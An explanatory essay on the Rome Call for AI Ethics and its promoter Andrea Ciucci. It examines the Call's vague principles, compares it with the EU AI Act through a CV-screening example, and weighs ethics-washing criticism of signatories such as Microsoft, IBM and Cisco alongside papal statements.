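# The Rome Call for AI Ethics, promoted by Andrea Ciucci: criticism and reception

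## What is the Rome Call, and what does a signatory promise?

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short, voluntary statement of principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory academy on bioethics, launched it in Rome on 28 February 2020, and Microsoft and IBM signed it the same day. Later signatories include Cisco, Qualcomm, Salesforce, many universities, and leaders from most of the world's major religions. Fr Andrea Ciucci, the Academy's chancellor, promotes and administers the Call as secretary general of the RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit Vatican body that Pope Francis set up in 2021 to spread it.

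Critics object that nobody can enforce such a text, that its wording is vague, and that companies can use it for ethics-washing, improving their reputation or avoiding regulation without changing their conduct. Much of this criticism concerns voluntary AI principles in general rather than the Rome Call. How far it applies here depends a good deal on what signatories have agreed to.

### The text

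The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is under 2,000 words long. It has an introduction, three parts headed Ethics, Education and Rights, and a list of six principles at the end.

In the Ethics part, the drafters start from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, quoting its articles on equal dignity and on discrimination. They count technology as progress only if it includes everyone, serves the good of humanity and of each person, and protects the planet. They add that people must know when they are interacting with a machine, and that nobody may use AI to exploit others, especially the vulnerable. An outsider could check an actual product against the first of these rules, but against little else in the document.

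The Education part is mostly about schools and has little to do with how a company builds software. It covers curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, lifelong learning and offline services for the elderly, and the use of AI to help people with disabilities study and work.

Most of the policy content is in the Rights part. Its main idea is a "duty of explanation": people should be able to learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision, and also what the system is for. The drafters stop short of declaring such a duty, though. They write only that "it will be essential to consider some form of" it. They also introduce the word "algor-ethics" (the promoters now usually write "algorethics"), which means building ethical principles into algorithms from the design stage, and they define it by six principles:

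- Transparency: AI systems must be explainable "in principle". The qualifier could mean that someone, somewhere, must be able to explain the system, or that the rule has exceptions.
- Inclusion: developers must take the needs of all human beings into account, so that everyone can benefit.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must proceed "with responsibility and transparency". This covers the hospital or bank that uses a system as well as the firm that built it.
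- Impartiality: do not create bias or act on it.
- Reliability: systems must be able to work reliably.
- Security and privacy: systems must work securely and respect the privacy of users. Someone whose face a street camera scans is not a user in the ordinary sense, so on a literal reading this principle does not reach them.

The entries on responsibility and reliability do little more than repeat their own names, and the drafters set no measure of bias or threshold for reliability. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the Academy's president at the time, described the text in the launch press release as a first attempt at a set of ethical criteria and "a first step which is a prelude to others" (RenAIssance Foundation, *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, 2022).

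The version on the Call's official website, on the RenAIssance Foundation's *The call* page, is more demanding than the signed text. It says systems must be "understandable to all", which is much harder to achieve than being explainable in principle. It replaces responsibility with accountability, explaining that someone must always answer for what a machine does. It also has signatories asking for AI whose sole goal is not greater profit, while the word "profit" appears nowhere in the signed text. The signed text is the safer version to judge a company against, since it is the one the first signatories put their names to.

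### Regulation and facial recognition

Press accounts of the launch differ on whether the signatories called for the regulation of facial recognition. Fox Business made that the main news in its headline, *Vatican joins IBM, Microsoft to call for facial recognition regulation*. TechRadar's *The Pope is getting on the AI bandwagon* likewise reports that the Vatican, IBM and Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition "and other intrusive technologies". The Catholic News Agency kept closer to the Call's wording, reporting a general appeal for new forms of regulation, with facial recognition as a special case.

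The sentence begins "New forms of regulation must be encouraged". The aim is to make AI more transparent and to get developers to follow ethical principles. The Rome Call singles out advanced technologies with "a higher risk of impacting human rights" and gives facial recognition as the only example. Microsoft and IBM did sign a text in favour of regulation, as the headlines reported, but the headlines overstated how specific the appeal was. The text doesn't propose a ban or a pause, mention police use, or specify who should encourage regulation.

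It is also unclear whether "regulation" here always means law. Earlier in the same part, the Pontifical Academy for Life says the ethical development of AI requires values, principles "and in some cases, legal regulations". This wording allows for binding rules but does not commit a signatory to support any particular one.

### What signing involves

The operative sentence of the signed text is mild: "the sponsors of the call express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. A company that signed it and then released an opaque system would have fallen short of the transparency principle, but it would be hard to identify a specific promise the company had broken.

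The RenAIssance Foundation describes signing in stronger terms. According to its summary page, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, and its press release *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) has similar language.

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page also sets four conditions for organisations that want to join, which are not in the text of the Call. A signatory must make "concrete commitments" to apply the principles; promote them in its own field and bring in possible new signatories; commit to reporting the initiatives it undertakes; and give the Call visibility. The second and fourth amount to publicity for the Call. In return, the signatory gets official membership, a place in a network and a mention on the website.

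| | Text signed in 2020 | Joining page |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the principles | A desire to work together to promote them | "Concrete commitments", which the page does not specify |
| Reporting | Nothing | A commitment to report initiatives, with no format, recipient or timetable |
| Outside audit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deadlines | Nothing | Nothing |
| Penalties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Removing a signatory | Nothing | Nothing |

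A critic who says the Call has no reporting duty is right about its text, but the joining terms do include one. That duty is limited, and because the joining page is undated, it is unclear whether Microsoft and IBM ever accepted it. Neither document covers audits, deadlines, penalties or the removal of signatories. By contrast, a breach of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, can lead to a fine.

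On the joining page, the Foundation says it wants organisations that "have not implemented policies or undertaken actions that are incompatible" with the principles. Applied strictly, this entry test would be demanding for any large technology company. But the Foundation does not explain who applies it or on what evidence, and the test covers only conduct before signing.

In practice, a signatory seems to write its own commitments. On its *Rome Call for AI Ethics* page, for example, the Canadian Council of Churches undertakes to discuss the principles with national and international partners and encourage them to consider signing. It also asks its governing board to call on member churches to study the Call, and gives itself six to twelve months to approach partner bodies, including a working group linked to the World Council of Churches. These commitments are concrete, but they are about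 spreading the Call. That may be all one can ask of a church body that builds no AI, though it offers little guidance on what a software company should promise.

Paglia said at the launch that joining would mean more than this for industry. According to the RenAIssance Foundation, he described it as a commitment that would affect companies' costs and how they develop and distribute products. Nothing in the signed text creates such costs, so they would have to come from what a company chose to do afterwards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the Call at the same event as an important step in promoting a "conversation" about technology and humanity. John Kelly III of IBM spoke of choosing carefully whom AI will benefit. In the remarks the Foundation published, neither man named a product or practice his company would change. TechRadar wrote at the time that nobody yet knew how the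 signatories would apply the principles.

### Who has signed

Besides Paglia, Smith and Kelly, the first signatories were Qu Dongyu, director-general of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and Paola Pisano, then Italy's minister for innovation. In October 2022 a group of universities joined at a summit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. The provost of the University of Florida (2022) was among those who signed.

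The promoters then turned to other religions. The two main events in *Il dialogo interreligioso alla prova dell’intelligenza artificiale* (Ciucci 2026), a survey of interreligious work on AI, are ceremonies that the Academy organised around the Call. On 10 January 2023 Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, representing the Council of the Chief Rabbinate in Jerusalem, and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, president of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed the Call in Rome. Pope Francis received the participants and, according to FAO's *AI Ethics* page, said that the Call "can be a useful tool for a common dialogue". He also gave an example more pointed than anything in the Call's text, saying that it was not acceptable to entrust a decision on an asylum seeker's life and fate to an algorithm.

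The other ceremony took place in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports sixteen new signatories and the representation of eleven world religions. According to Ciucci, Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh, Confucian, Baha'i and Zoroastrian leaders took part. Justin Welby signed as Archbishop of Canterbury on 30 April 2024, between the two ceremonies.

Large companies have signed one at a time. Chuck Robbins, chief executive of the network equipment maker Cisco, signed on 24 April 2024 after an audience with the Pope. He said in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024) that the principles align with what Cisco already believes. The chip designer Qualcomm followed in June 2025 and the business software company Salesforce on 27 October 2025.

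The signatories since then have been smaller. Between November 2025 and January 2026 the RenAIssance Foundation added the Ursuline Academy (a school in Dallas), the Arrupe Virtual Learning Institute, the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya and the Roya Institute for Global Justice to its civil-society list. The Roya Institute describes its signing as part of its work on human rights and discrimination. By December 2026 the news on the foundation's home page showed no further signing by a large technology company. The most recent item was a cooperation agreement of 16 November 2026 between the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, whose president had signed the Call almost four years earlier.

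Ciucci puts the total at several dozen digital companies and more than two hundred universities. Individuals can also add their names, but the RenAIssance Foundation lists them separately on its *Endorsers* page. These numbers may not be evidence that the Call has had an effect.

### Who runs it, and whose document it is

The Call bears no individual author's name. Ciucci attributes the text to experts from several fields, working at the end of two years in which the Academy had studied technology, ethics and human life. He does not claim to have written it. (His article also dates the launch to 26 February 2020. The text and the press release both have 28 February.)

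Paglia represented the initiative publicly at the start. The launch release names him as its sponsor, and Pope Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation at Paglia's proposal on 12 April 2021. Paolo Benanti, a priest who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University, has been one of the Call's main proponents and is the Foundation's scientific director. Ciucci has the administrative role. The Foundation's page about itself, which dates from Paglia's presidency, lists him as secretariat coordinator, and more recent pages list him as secretary general. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro has since succeeded Paglia as president of both the Academy and the Foundation.

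The Foundation is legally an instrument of the Academy and has its seat at the Academy's offices in Vatican City. Its stated tasks are to promote ethical reflection on new technology, to work with states, universities and companies to spread the Call, and to raise money for this work. They do not include monitoring signatories. The page that states these tasks also lists five people, and none of their job titles suggests that they check on signatories.

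Ciucci writes that one of the Holy See's academic institutions proposed the Call to everyone involved in developing AI, and that it is not a document of the Holy See itself, the central government of the Catholic Church. He adds that the promoters deliberately kept its website off the Vatican's domain to make that clear. He considers this detail decisive for the interreligious signings, because the promoters could invite a rabbi or a Buddhist leader to sign an open text rather than a Catholic one. Early press coverage tended to treat the Call as the Vatican's own, and TechRadar called it "the Vatican's pledge".

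The Call is less separate from the Holy See than Ciucci's claim suggests. The Vatican's main website also hosts the text, a pope created the Foundation, and the Holy See's press office publicised the Hiroshima event. Elsewhere in the same article, Ciucci calls the text a document that the Holy See promoted. His claim is most accurate about authorship and authority, since the Holy See did not issue the text and signing it does not mean accepting any Catholic teaching.

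The openness probably also explains some of the vagueness. A text that Microsoft, the FAO, a Sikh leader and a Dallas school can all sign is unlikely to set a numerical limit on bias. Ciucci sees this breadth as a strength. He argues that people who insist on agreeing about fundamental principles before cooperating fall into a trap of method and prevent agreement even on specific points.

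## Is a voluntary pledge too weak beside a law such as the EU AI Act?

The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) made this criticism bluntly three days after the signing. According to the article, the Call encourages "new forms of regulation" but proposes no specific way to bring them about and no restrictions on high-risk technologies such as facial recognition. The article calls for practical ways to apply the principles, independent oversight, and openness about how companies reach decisions. Without legal restrictions, it argues, trusting signatories to keep the principles "would be an act of blind faith".

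The text of the Call confirms both factual points. On the day of the launch, Fortune (2020) had predicted that the Call, like other AI ethics charters, might be criticized as vague, impractical and lacking enforcement. It gave the transparency principle as an example, because some of the most effective machine-learning algorithms are extremely hard for people to interpret.

Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, said in Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* that technology companies need binding, detailed policies that hold them accountable, and that "specificity is critical" for tackling the harms. Her institute wanted companies to let outside researchers analyse their technology and to protect whistleblowers. The news story is about the Call, but her remarks concern technology companies in general and do not mention the Call.

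Whittaker was asking for both detail and binding force, but a pledge can be detailed without being binding. A signatory could promise to publish its hiring software's rejection rates for women and for men each year, and outsiders could then check, without going to court, whether it had kept that promise. So it is hard to hold signatories to the Call both because it is voluntary and because its drafters chose general wording.

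An Academy spokesperson told Axios that the Call was a "first step toward awareness and engagement" with other companies and international institutions. The Academy did not present it as a substitute for rules, and the critics were judging it by a more ambitious aim than the one the spokesperson described.

### The example of a CV-screening tool

Suppose a software company that has signed the Call sells a tool for ranking job applicants. The company trained it on the CVs of people its clients had hired, most of them men. The tool selects 30% of male applicants and 18% of female applicants for interview. A woman it rejected wants to know why.

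The Call's impartiality principle forbids the company to "create or act according to bias". The company could reply that it never set out to favour men, or that the gap between men and women reflects differences in experience. Readers could test for bias by comparing the share of all men and women who get through, or by comparing only applicants with similar qualifications. The drafters didn't choose between these measures or say who should. On transparency, the company can say that an engineer with enough time could explain the ranking, which may satisfy the words "in principle" but leaves the applicant without an explanation.

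The EU AI Act sets duties according to what a system is for. Annex III lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems if they do only minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. Ranking applicants by their likely performance is a form of profiling, so a tool that does this is high-risk, and both the company that makes it (the "provider") and the employer that uses it (the "deployer") have duties under the Act.

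| | Rome Call, as signed in 2020 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk class | None | High-risk: Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 4 |
| Bias | "Do not create or act according to bias" | Article 10: examine the data for possible bias, then take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it |
| Records | Nothing | Article 12: automatic logs. Articles 19 and 26: keep them for at least six months |
| Explanation | Explainable "in principle" | Article 13: information that lets the employer interpret the results. Article 86: an explanation for the applicant |
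| Human oversight | A general duty to act responsibly | Articles 14 and 26: a competent person with the authority to overrule the tool |
| Check before sale | Nothing | Article 43: conformity assessment |
| Penalty | None | Article 99: up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower) |

The Act is much more precise than the Call about who must do what, but its rules on bias leave more open. Article 10 does not settle whether a gap between 30% and 18% is acceptable, so the charge of vagueness applies to the law too, though to a lesser degree. The EU does have a process for filling in the detail, which the Call lacks. It has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards, and a provider that follows the published ones is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Regulators and courts can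 settle what remains.

Conformity assessment is also weaker than it sounds. Article 43 lets providers of hiring tools carry out the assessment themselves, so a CV-screening tool can go on sale without being tested by an independent inspector. The Act still requires more than the Call does, because the provider must prepare documentation that a national authority can demand to see, and the authority can act if the documentation is wrong.

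### The timetable in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties binds the company yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law came into force, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, the law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, including employment tools. For high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

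The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to a timeline, updated in October 2026, in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still under development.

The postponement has left it unclear whether the applicant already has a right to an explanation. White & Case points out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86, which grants this right, is in a different chapter. A lawyer could therefore argue that she already has it. But Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system are among those the EU postponed, so the argument might well fail.

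Other parts of the Act do apply. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain practices, including most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. The Next Web looked for restrictions like these in the Call and found none. Discrimination law and the General Data Protection Regulation also protect job applicants in the EU. Article 22 of the Regulation limits fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person.

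As of December 2026, the company in the example faces no penalties under the pledge, and the relevant penalties under the Act are a year away. The Call's defenders could fairly point out that the pledge came first. A company that took the impartiality principle seriously in 2020 had nearly eight years to test its hiring software before the Act required it to.

### Ciucci's argument about fear and wonder

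The promoters' most developed reply is in Ciucci's 2026 article on interreligious dialogue. He describes what religious leaders have brought to the AI debate. He does not mention The Next Web, Whittaker or the EU AI Act, but his argument bears directly on whether an ethical text needs enforcement.

Ciucci accepts that rules are necessary, and he credits the religions with pointing out that no area is free of responsibility and that some risks call for sanctions. But he objects to an ethics based only on fear. Fear may work in the short term, he argues, because people who see a technology advancing without limit or control will call for ethics to defend them from it, but the longer-term effects may be worse. Treating ethics as an emergency remedy implies that acting justly matters less in quiet times. Such an ethics also tends to become containment, and Ciucci notes how common the word "guardrail"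 now is in discussions of AI. People accept rules of this sort like bitter medicine, to avoid something worse, and free themselves of them as soon as they can.

He would rather start from wonder at what the technology makes possible, provided the wonder isn't naive. He says that on a road, having a destination matters more than the guardrails. Engineers can use an ethics with a goal all the time, even when nothing has gone wrong, and they have less reason to resent it. He sees it as suited to healthy people who want to do good as well as sick people who want to avoid harm.

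The history of the AI Act gives this argument some support. The EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems before they applied. It also softened the rule on AI literacy, which once required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI and now requires them to take measures that support such knowledge. Missing standards were a real problem, but the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), describes the language around the amendment as one of "simplification", "burden reduction" and competitiveness. Ciucci would expect much the same language from people who had only ever tolerated the rule. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and complains that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time.

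The AI Act regulates how a company builds a CV-screening tool, but it does not address whether the company should build one, or whether employers should choose people this way at all. An executive who took the Call seriously might consider those questions. The Call can also be used in countries that have no AI law. Yoshiharu Tomatsu, president of Religions for Peace Japan, said of the interreligious work that an ethical framework can inspire legislators. If so, a pledge might eventually help produce the binding rules that its critics want.

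A company can abandon a pledge far more easily than a government can abandon a law, which weakens the argument. To delay its own rules, the EU had to pass an amendment in public and write new dates into it. A signatory that loses interest in the Call doesn't have to do anything to abandon it. If people do abandon rules as soon as they can, that seems a reason to make the rules hard to abandon. Ciucci's contrast also depends on companies feeling the wonder he describes strongly enough to make sacrifices for it. His evidence is speeches by religious leaders, who have no product to sell, and he offers no example of a company that made such sacrifices.

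On the whole, Ciucci sees a different purpose for the Call than its critics do. A text that changes what engineers want to build could be valuable even without fines. It would still be of little use to the woman the tool rejected, who needs somebody with a duty to answer her. The RenAIssance Foundation also makes this defence harder to maintain by describing signing as a commitment to comply, since critics can then reasonably ask who checks compliance.

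Ciucci's view of the role of religion may help explain why nobody does. He is critical of the statement from the Rome Summit on AI Ethics, a meeting of Christian and Jewish leaders and academics at the Vatican in October 2025. Its signatories called themselves "essential judges" of AI's goodness. He thinks the statement shows a distrust of the modern world and a retreat from dialogue between equals towards a claim of moral superiority. He is therefore unlikely to want the Foundation to judge Microsoft.

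### Leo XIV and the case for law

The present pope, Leo XIV, has asked for much of what the critics wanted. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) on AI published on 25 May 2026, he writes that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract". He also asks for strong laws, oversight by independent bodies, users who understand the technology, and politicians who accept their own responsibility for it.

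Several of his paragraphs could apply to the CV-screening tool. Employment is first on his list of sensitive decisions that people risk handing over entirely to automated systems. He warns that when an algorithm selects who is worthy and no one is responsible for the judgment, exclusion appears neutral and becomes hard to contest. He also explains accountability more fully than the Call does. It means that people can identify who must account for, justify and monitor a decision, and that they can challenge it and get a remedy for any harm.

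In another passage, Leo writes that making AI more moral is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few", and he wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks involved. He is writing about those who control AI and does not direct this at the Rome Call, but the criticism is awkward for any principles that companies help to launch. The Call's promoters could answer that they have since brought in universities and most of the world's major religions.

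The encyclical, however, only partly supports the lawyers against Ciucci. Leo also writes that the issue "is not limited to regulation", and that regulating AI is not enough. He wants to "disarm" it, meaning to free it from the race for military and commercial dominance and from monopoly control. He appeals to developers to embed values in their work, which is close to what the Call's promoters mean by algorethics. The Call's own text encouraged regulation in 2020, but the Church now gives it more weight and is more specific about oversight and remedies.

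Leo was more direct on 30 October 2026, at a Vatican meeting of AI researchers and other experts. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that institutions able to put them into practice are missing, especially international ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was there, reproduces the English text of the five main points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). The last calls for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and get remedies for harm.

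The headline of the Associated Press article *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) is slightly too strong, because Leo called this "perhaps" the most urgent challenge. His list closely resembles the one in The Next Web's criticism of the Call six and a half years earlier. Both include independent oversight and mechanisms for putting principles into practice, though none of Leo's five points mentions the Call. A promoter could take his remark about known principles as a sign that the Call has done its job, while a critic could take it as an admission that principles were never the hard part. The speech is compatible with both readings, and on either one, more principles would not help much.

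### Whether the encyclical replaced the Call

A day after the encyclical came out, The Next Web's *Pope Leo's first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* said that the encyclical "formally supersedes" the Rome Call, which the outlet's earlier coverage had criticised for lacking enforcement. The article gives no source for the claim that the Rome Call has been superseded.

The claim that the encyclical replaced the Call looks wrong. In the part on AI and its governance, Leo neither names the Call nor withdraws it. He refers readers to earlier Church contributions on AI, listed in note 123: the 2025 doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova*, two messages and an address by Pope Francis, a paper from the International Theological Commission, and a message of Leo's own. The Call's absence from this list may be a snub, or it may only reflect Ciucci's point that the Call is not a document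 of the Holy See. If he is right, an encyclical could hardly replace it formally, because an encyclical is a pope's teaching and the Call is a text that outside organisations chose to sign. Whether Microsoft's signature stands depends on what Microsoft and the promoters do about it.

Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, who heads both the Academy and the Foundation, endorsed the Call when he opened a conference at the Lateran Palace on the day the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared. The Rome Call website's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026) reports that he cited the encyclical with approval and said that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today". His remarks are good evidence that the Call is still in use, because he runs the bodies that would have to retire it, but weak evidence that it is adequate, because he has an obvious interest in supporting it.

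The Next Web is more convincing when it notes, in the same article, that papal documents have no legal force outside the Catholic Church. Leo can ask for independent oversight and legal remedies, but neither he nor the Call can impose them on a software company. That depends on legislators, and in the EU the applicant in the example has to wait until December 2027.

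## Does the Call serve as ethics-washing for Microsoft, IBM and Cisco?

The ethics-washing charge is that companies benefit from a pledge being weak, as one without penalties may be. The Next Web made this charge against the Rome Call by name in its March 2020 article. Axios, in a report on the Call, quoted the journalist Karen Hao's better-known line about "a trap of ethics-washing, where genuine action gets replaced by superficial promises", but Hao had written it the year before about organisations' AI ethics guidelines in general.

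The charge of ethics-washing combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the companies gain moral standing from the Call. Evidence for this would include publicity and honours, and ideally some sign that people think better of the companies as a result. The second is that they give up nothing, which depends on what they had already promised and whether any of them dropped a sale or changed a product because of the Call. The third and most serious is that they use the pledge to ward off or shape regulation. Showing this would require lobbying records, or equally direct evidence, in which the pledge plays a part. A company could easily gain moral standing from the Call without using it to influence regulation.

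### Prestige

Microsoft and the Academy were already partners, on a small scale, a year before Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed the Call. Dobush (2019), in *That Time Microsoft President Brad Smith Met the Pope*, reported that Smith discussed the ethical use of AI with Pope Francis in February 2019, and that Microsoft and the Academy would jointly sponsor a prize for a doctoral dissertation on the subject. According to America Magazine (2019), the winner would receive €6,000 and an invitation to Microsoft's headquarters.

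The companies seem to have made the first contact. "It was the companies that called us", Paglia says in a newspaper page that the Academy published as advertising (Pontificia Accademia per la Vita, 2020). He told Vatican News, in remarks reproduced by the Fondazione Mediterraneo, that Microsoft asked for the meeting and that IBM and other multinationals followed. In his view, they did so because they know most of their managers are engineers, whose outlook is technocratic rather than ethical. That may be true, though IBM had published its own ethical principles in 2018. A company with its own principles might still want advice, but it might also want an authority that it could not supply itself.

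Paglia also told reporters that the partnership grew out of friendships he had developed with the leaders of the technology companies. His friendship with Smith lasted. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Vatican City, February 25-26, 2022* (2022) describes a private visit at which Paglia met Smith and Smith's chief of staff, Carol Ann Browne, with their spouses, and says that the meeting was also a chance to reaffirm Microsoft's support for the Call. There is nothing improper about this, but Paglia was running the initiative at the time, and it is awkward to say publicly that a friend's company is falling short.

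Signatories also received more visible honours. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*, Francis (2023) greeted Smith and IBM's Dario Gil by name, right after the rabbi and the sheikh who had come for the interreligious signing. Cisco's chief executive had an audience with the pope on the morning he signed.

The companies did some of the promotion themselves. In May and June 2022 Smith endorsed the Call in three videos on his personal social media channels. They received "thousands of views", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report*, which is not many for the president of Microsoft. IBM did more, organising the October 2022 summit at Notre Dame with the Pontifical Academy for Life and the university. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab hosted the event, and more than 130 people from 40 institutions came. Ciucci was on the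 programme for the Academy, and an IBM vice-president, Betsy Greytok, moderated a panel the same day. Gil and Archbishop Paglia then opened the ceremony at which eight universities signed, according to the Tech Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. IBM, itself a signatory, thus helped to recruit others, as the Foundation's joining terms ask of every member.

IBM later used this prestige commercially. Its article on the 2024 ceremony in Hiroshima begins with the world's religions gathering to discuss AI, and a few paragraphs later promotes watsonx, IBM's data and AI platform, and the transparency of its Granite models. John Kelly III had been open about the Call's appeal at the launch. In the RenAIssance Foundation's press release, he said that society would trust AI more when people saw that the companies behind it were "directly addressing questions of trust and responsibility".

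None of this measures what the public thinks of Microsoft or IBM. Still, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) described the Call as "a gold standard of best AI practices" and named both companies among the first signatories, without giving an example of a practice. That is very favorable publicity for both companies. The claim about moral standing looks correct, although companies get some credit for almost any decent thing they do in public, and that alone doesn't make the act a sham.

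### Who pays for it

At the time of Cisco's signing, Paolo Benanti, the Foundation's scientific director, said in Fortune Italia's *La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro* that research bodies and individuals support the Call through voluntary contributions. He said that taking money from signatories "would be a conflict of interest".

This is a good rule, and if the Foundation follows it, the crudest version of the charge, that Microsoft is paying the Vatican for its approval, is false. But compliance is hard to check. The RenAIssance Foundation's website gives bank details for donations but names no donors, and its activity report for 2022–23 contains no accounts. It is also unclear how the rule applies to universities, since they are research bodies and many have signed the Call.

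A ban on signatories' money also doesn't cover help in kind. IBM's work on the Notre Dame summit had some value to the Call, regardless of who paid for it. More recently, the Academy organised its May 2026 conference on AI and human dignity with the consultancy Deloitte Central Mediterranean, according to the Rome Call website. By Benanti's own reasoning, the Foundation ought to publish a list of donors and co-organisers, which would be short and would settle the matter.

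### What the companies already believed

Cisco says that transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy, security and reliability guide its AI development, and that these principles are "largely aligned" with the Call's six. The two lists match closely. Cisco's fairness corresponds to the Call's impartiality, and its accountability to the Call's responsibility. The Call also combines privacy and security, which Cisco lists separately.

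Inclusion is the only one of the Call's six principles with no counterpart on Cisco's list. In the text signed in 2020 it is potentially the most expensive of them, because it extends to the needs of all human beings. A network company that took this literally might have to think about villages where nobody can pay for a network. But Cisco's article uses the later wording from the Call's website, where inclusion means that systems must not discriminate against anyone, which adds little to fairness.

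IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency date from 2018, two years before the Call, and IBM says it was one of the first major companies to set up an AI ethics board. The Next Web observed in 2020 that the Call's values were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's.

The promoters are open about the overlap. At Cisco's signing, Paglia, then president of the RenAIssance Foundation, spoke of combining the company's "already present corporate commitment" with the Call's principles. Robbins made the same point for Cisco in his remark about its existing beliefs. The overlap makes it hard to credit the Call with anything the companies were already doing, but it is no sign of bad faith, since it would be strange for a company to sign a text that contradicted its own policies.

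IBM and Microsoft, the first corporate signatories, both claimed at the time that ethics cost them money. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Kelly said at the launch that IBM does not "simply hand over our technology to anyone who will pay for it". Microsoft had said it would never sell facial recognition for government surveillance. It also claimed that its ethics committee's advice had cut off "significant sales", which The Next Web cited as an example of poor transparency. If these statements are true, the companies gave up some sales, but they did so under their own policies and before they signed.

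Kahn identified cloud computing as a business where the Call might have cost them more. Microsoft and IBM both counted on renting out computing power and selling AI services for much of their growth, and neither had said whether it would police what customers ran on its machines. Microsoft had recently won a large Pentagon cloud contract, and Kahn suggested that the Vatican might be uncomfortable with some of the military work involved, such as targeted killing by drone. The Call's responsibility principle covers those who "design and deploy" AI, and a company that only rents out the servers could plausibly say it does neither.

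So signing itself, apart from anything the companies did afterwards, seems to have cost them very little. The main evidence to the contrary is Paglia's statement that joining would have consequences for industry's costs, but he was describing what he expected to happen.

### Regulation

The claim that companies use the Call to ward off regulation is difficult to reconcile with the text they signed, which advocates regulation. The Next Web answered that large technology companies had come to see new rules as inevitable and hoped to shape them. It cited Mark Zuckerberg, who had publicly called for more regulation of his industry and suggested what form it should take. But his company, Facebook, had not signed the Call.

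Kahn reports that some critics have accused the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed organisation with its own ethical principles, of using its influence to weaken government regulation. Microsoft and IBM both belong to the Partnership, but the accusation is not about the Call, and Kahn does not say who the critics are or which regulations they meant.

Jay Richards, a conservative Catholic writer at the Discovery Institute, had nearly the opposite worry, that the giants want rules because rules can keep small competitors out of the market. In Mind Matters' *Why Does the Vatican Need Microsoft?* (2020), he quotes the Call's sentence on new forms of regulation and calls the initiative "an ecclesiastical version of regulatory capture". Regulatory capture normally means that an industry has gained control of the agency meant to regulate it. The Academy regulates nobody, so the comparison is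 loose, but Richards makes a fair point that heavy paperwork hurts a start-up more than it hurts IBM. However, the Call contains no licensing scheme or compliance rule that would favour a large firm, and Richards doesn't explain how it would keep competitors out.

Taken together, these critics would fault the companies whether they opposed regulation (evasion) or supported it (moulding or capture). Asking which rules a company supports would avoid this problem, but there is little evidence to go on. Axios reported that IBM had called for "targeted regulation" of AI. That could mean strict duties for dangerous uses and few for the rest, roughly as in the EU AI Act, or hardly any duties at all. The Call's wording is loose enough to cover both.

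The critics could have made more of who attended the launch. The European Commission had published its white paper on AI only days earlier, and David Sassoli, president of the European Parliament, was at the ceremony. The Academy had advertised that Smith and Kelly would meet him there to discuss ethical and regulatory questions. The Vatican thus brought executives of two companies together with the head of a legislature that would later vote on AI. But Microsoft and IBM hardly need the Vatican's help to get a meeting in Brussels, and the Parliament went on to pass a law that binds them both.

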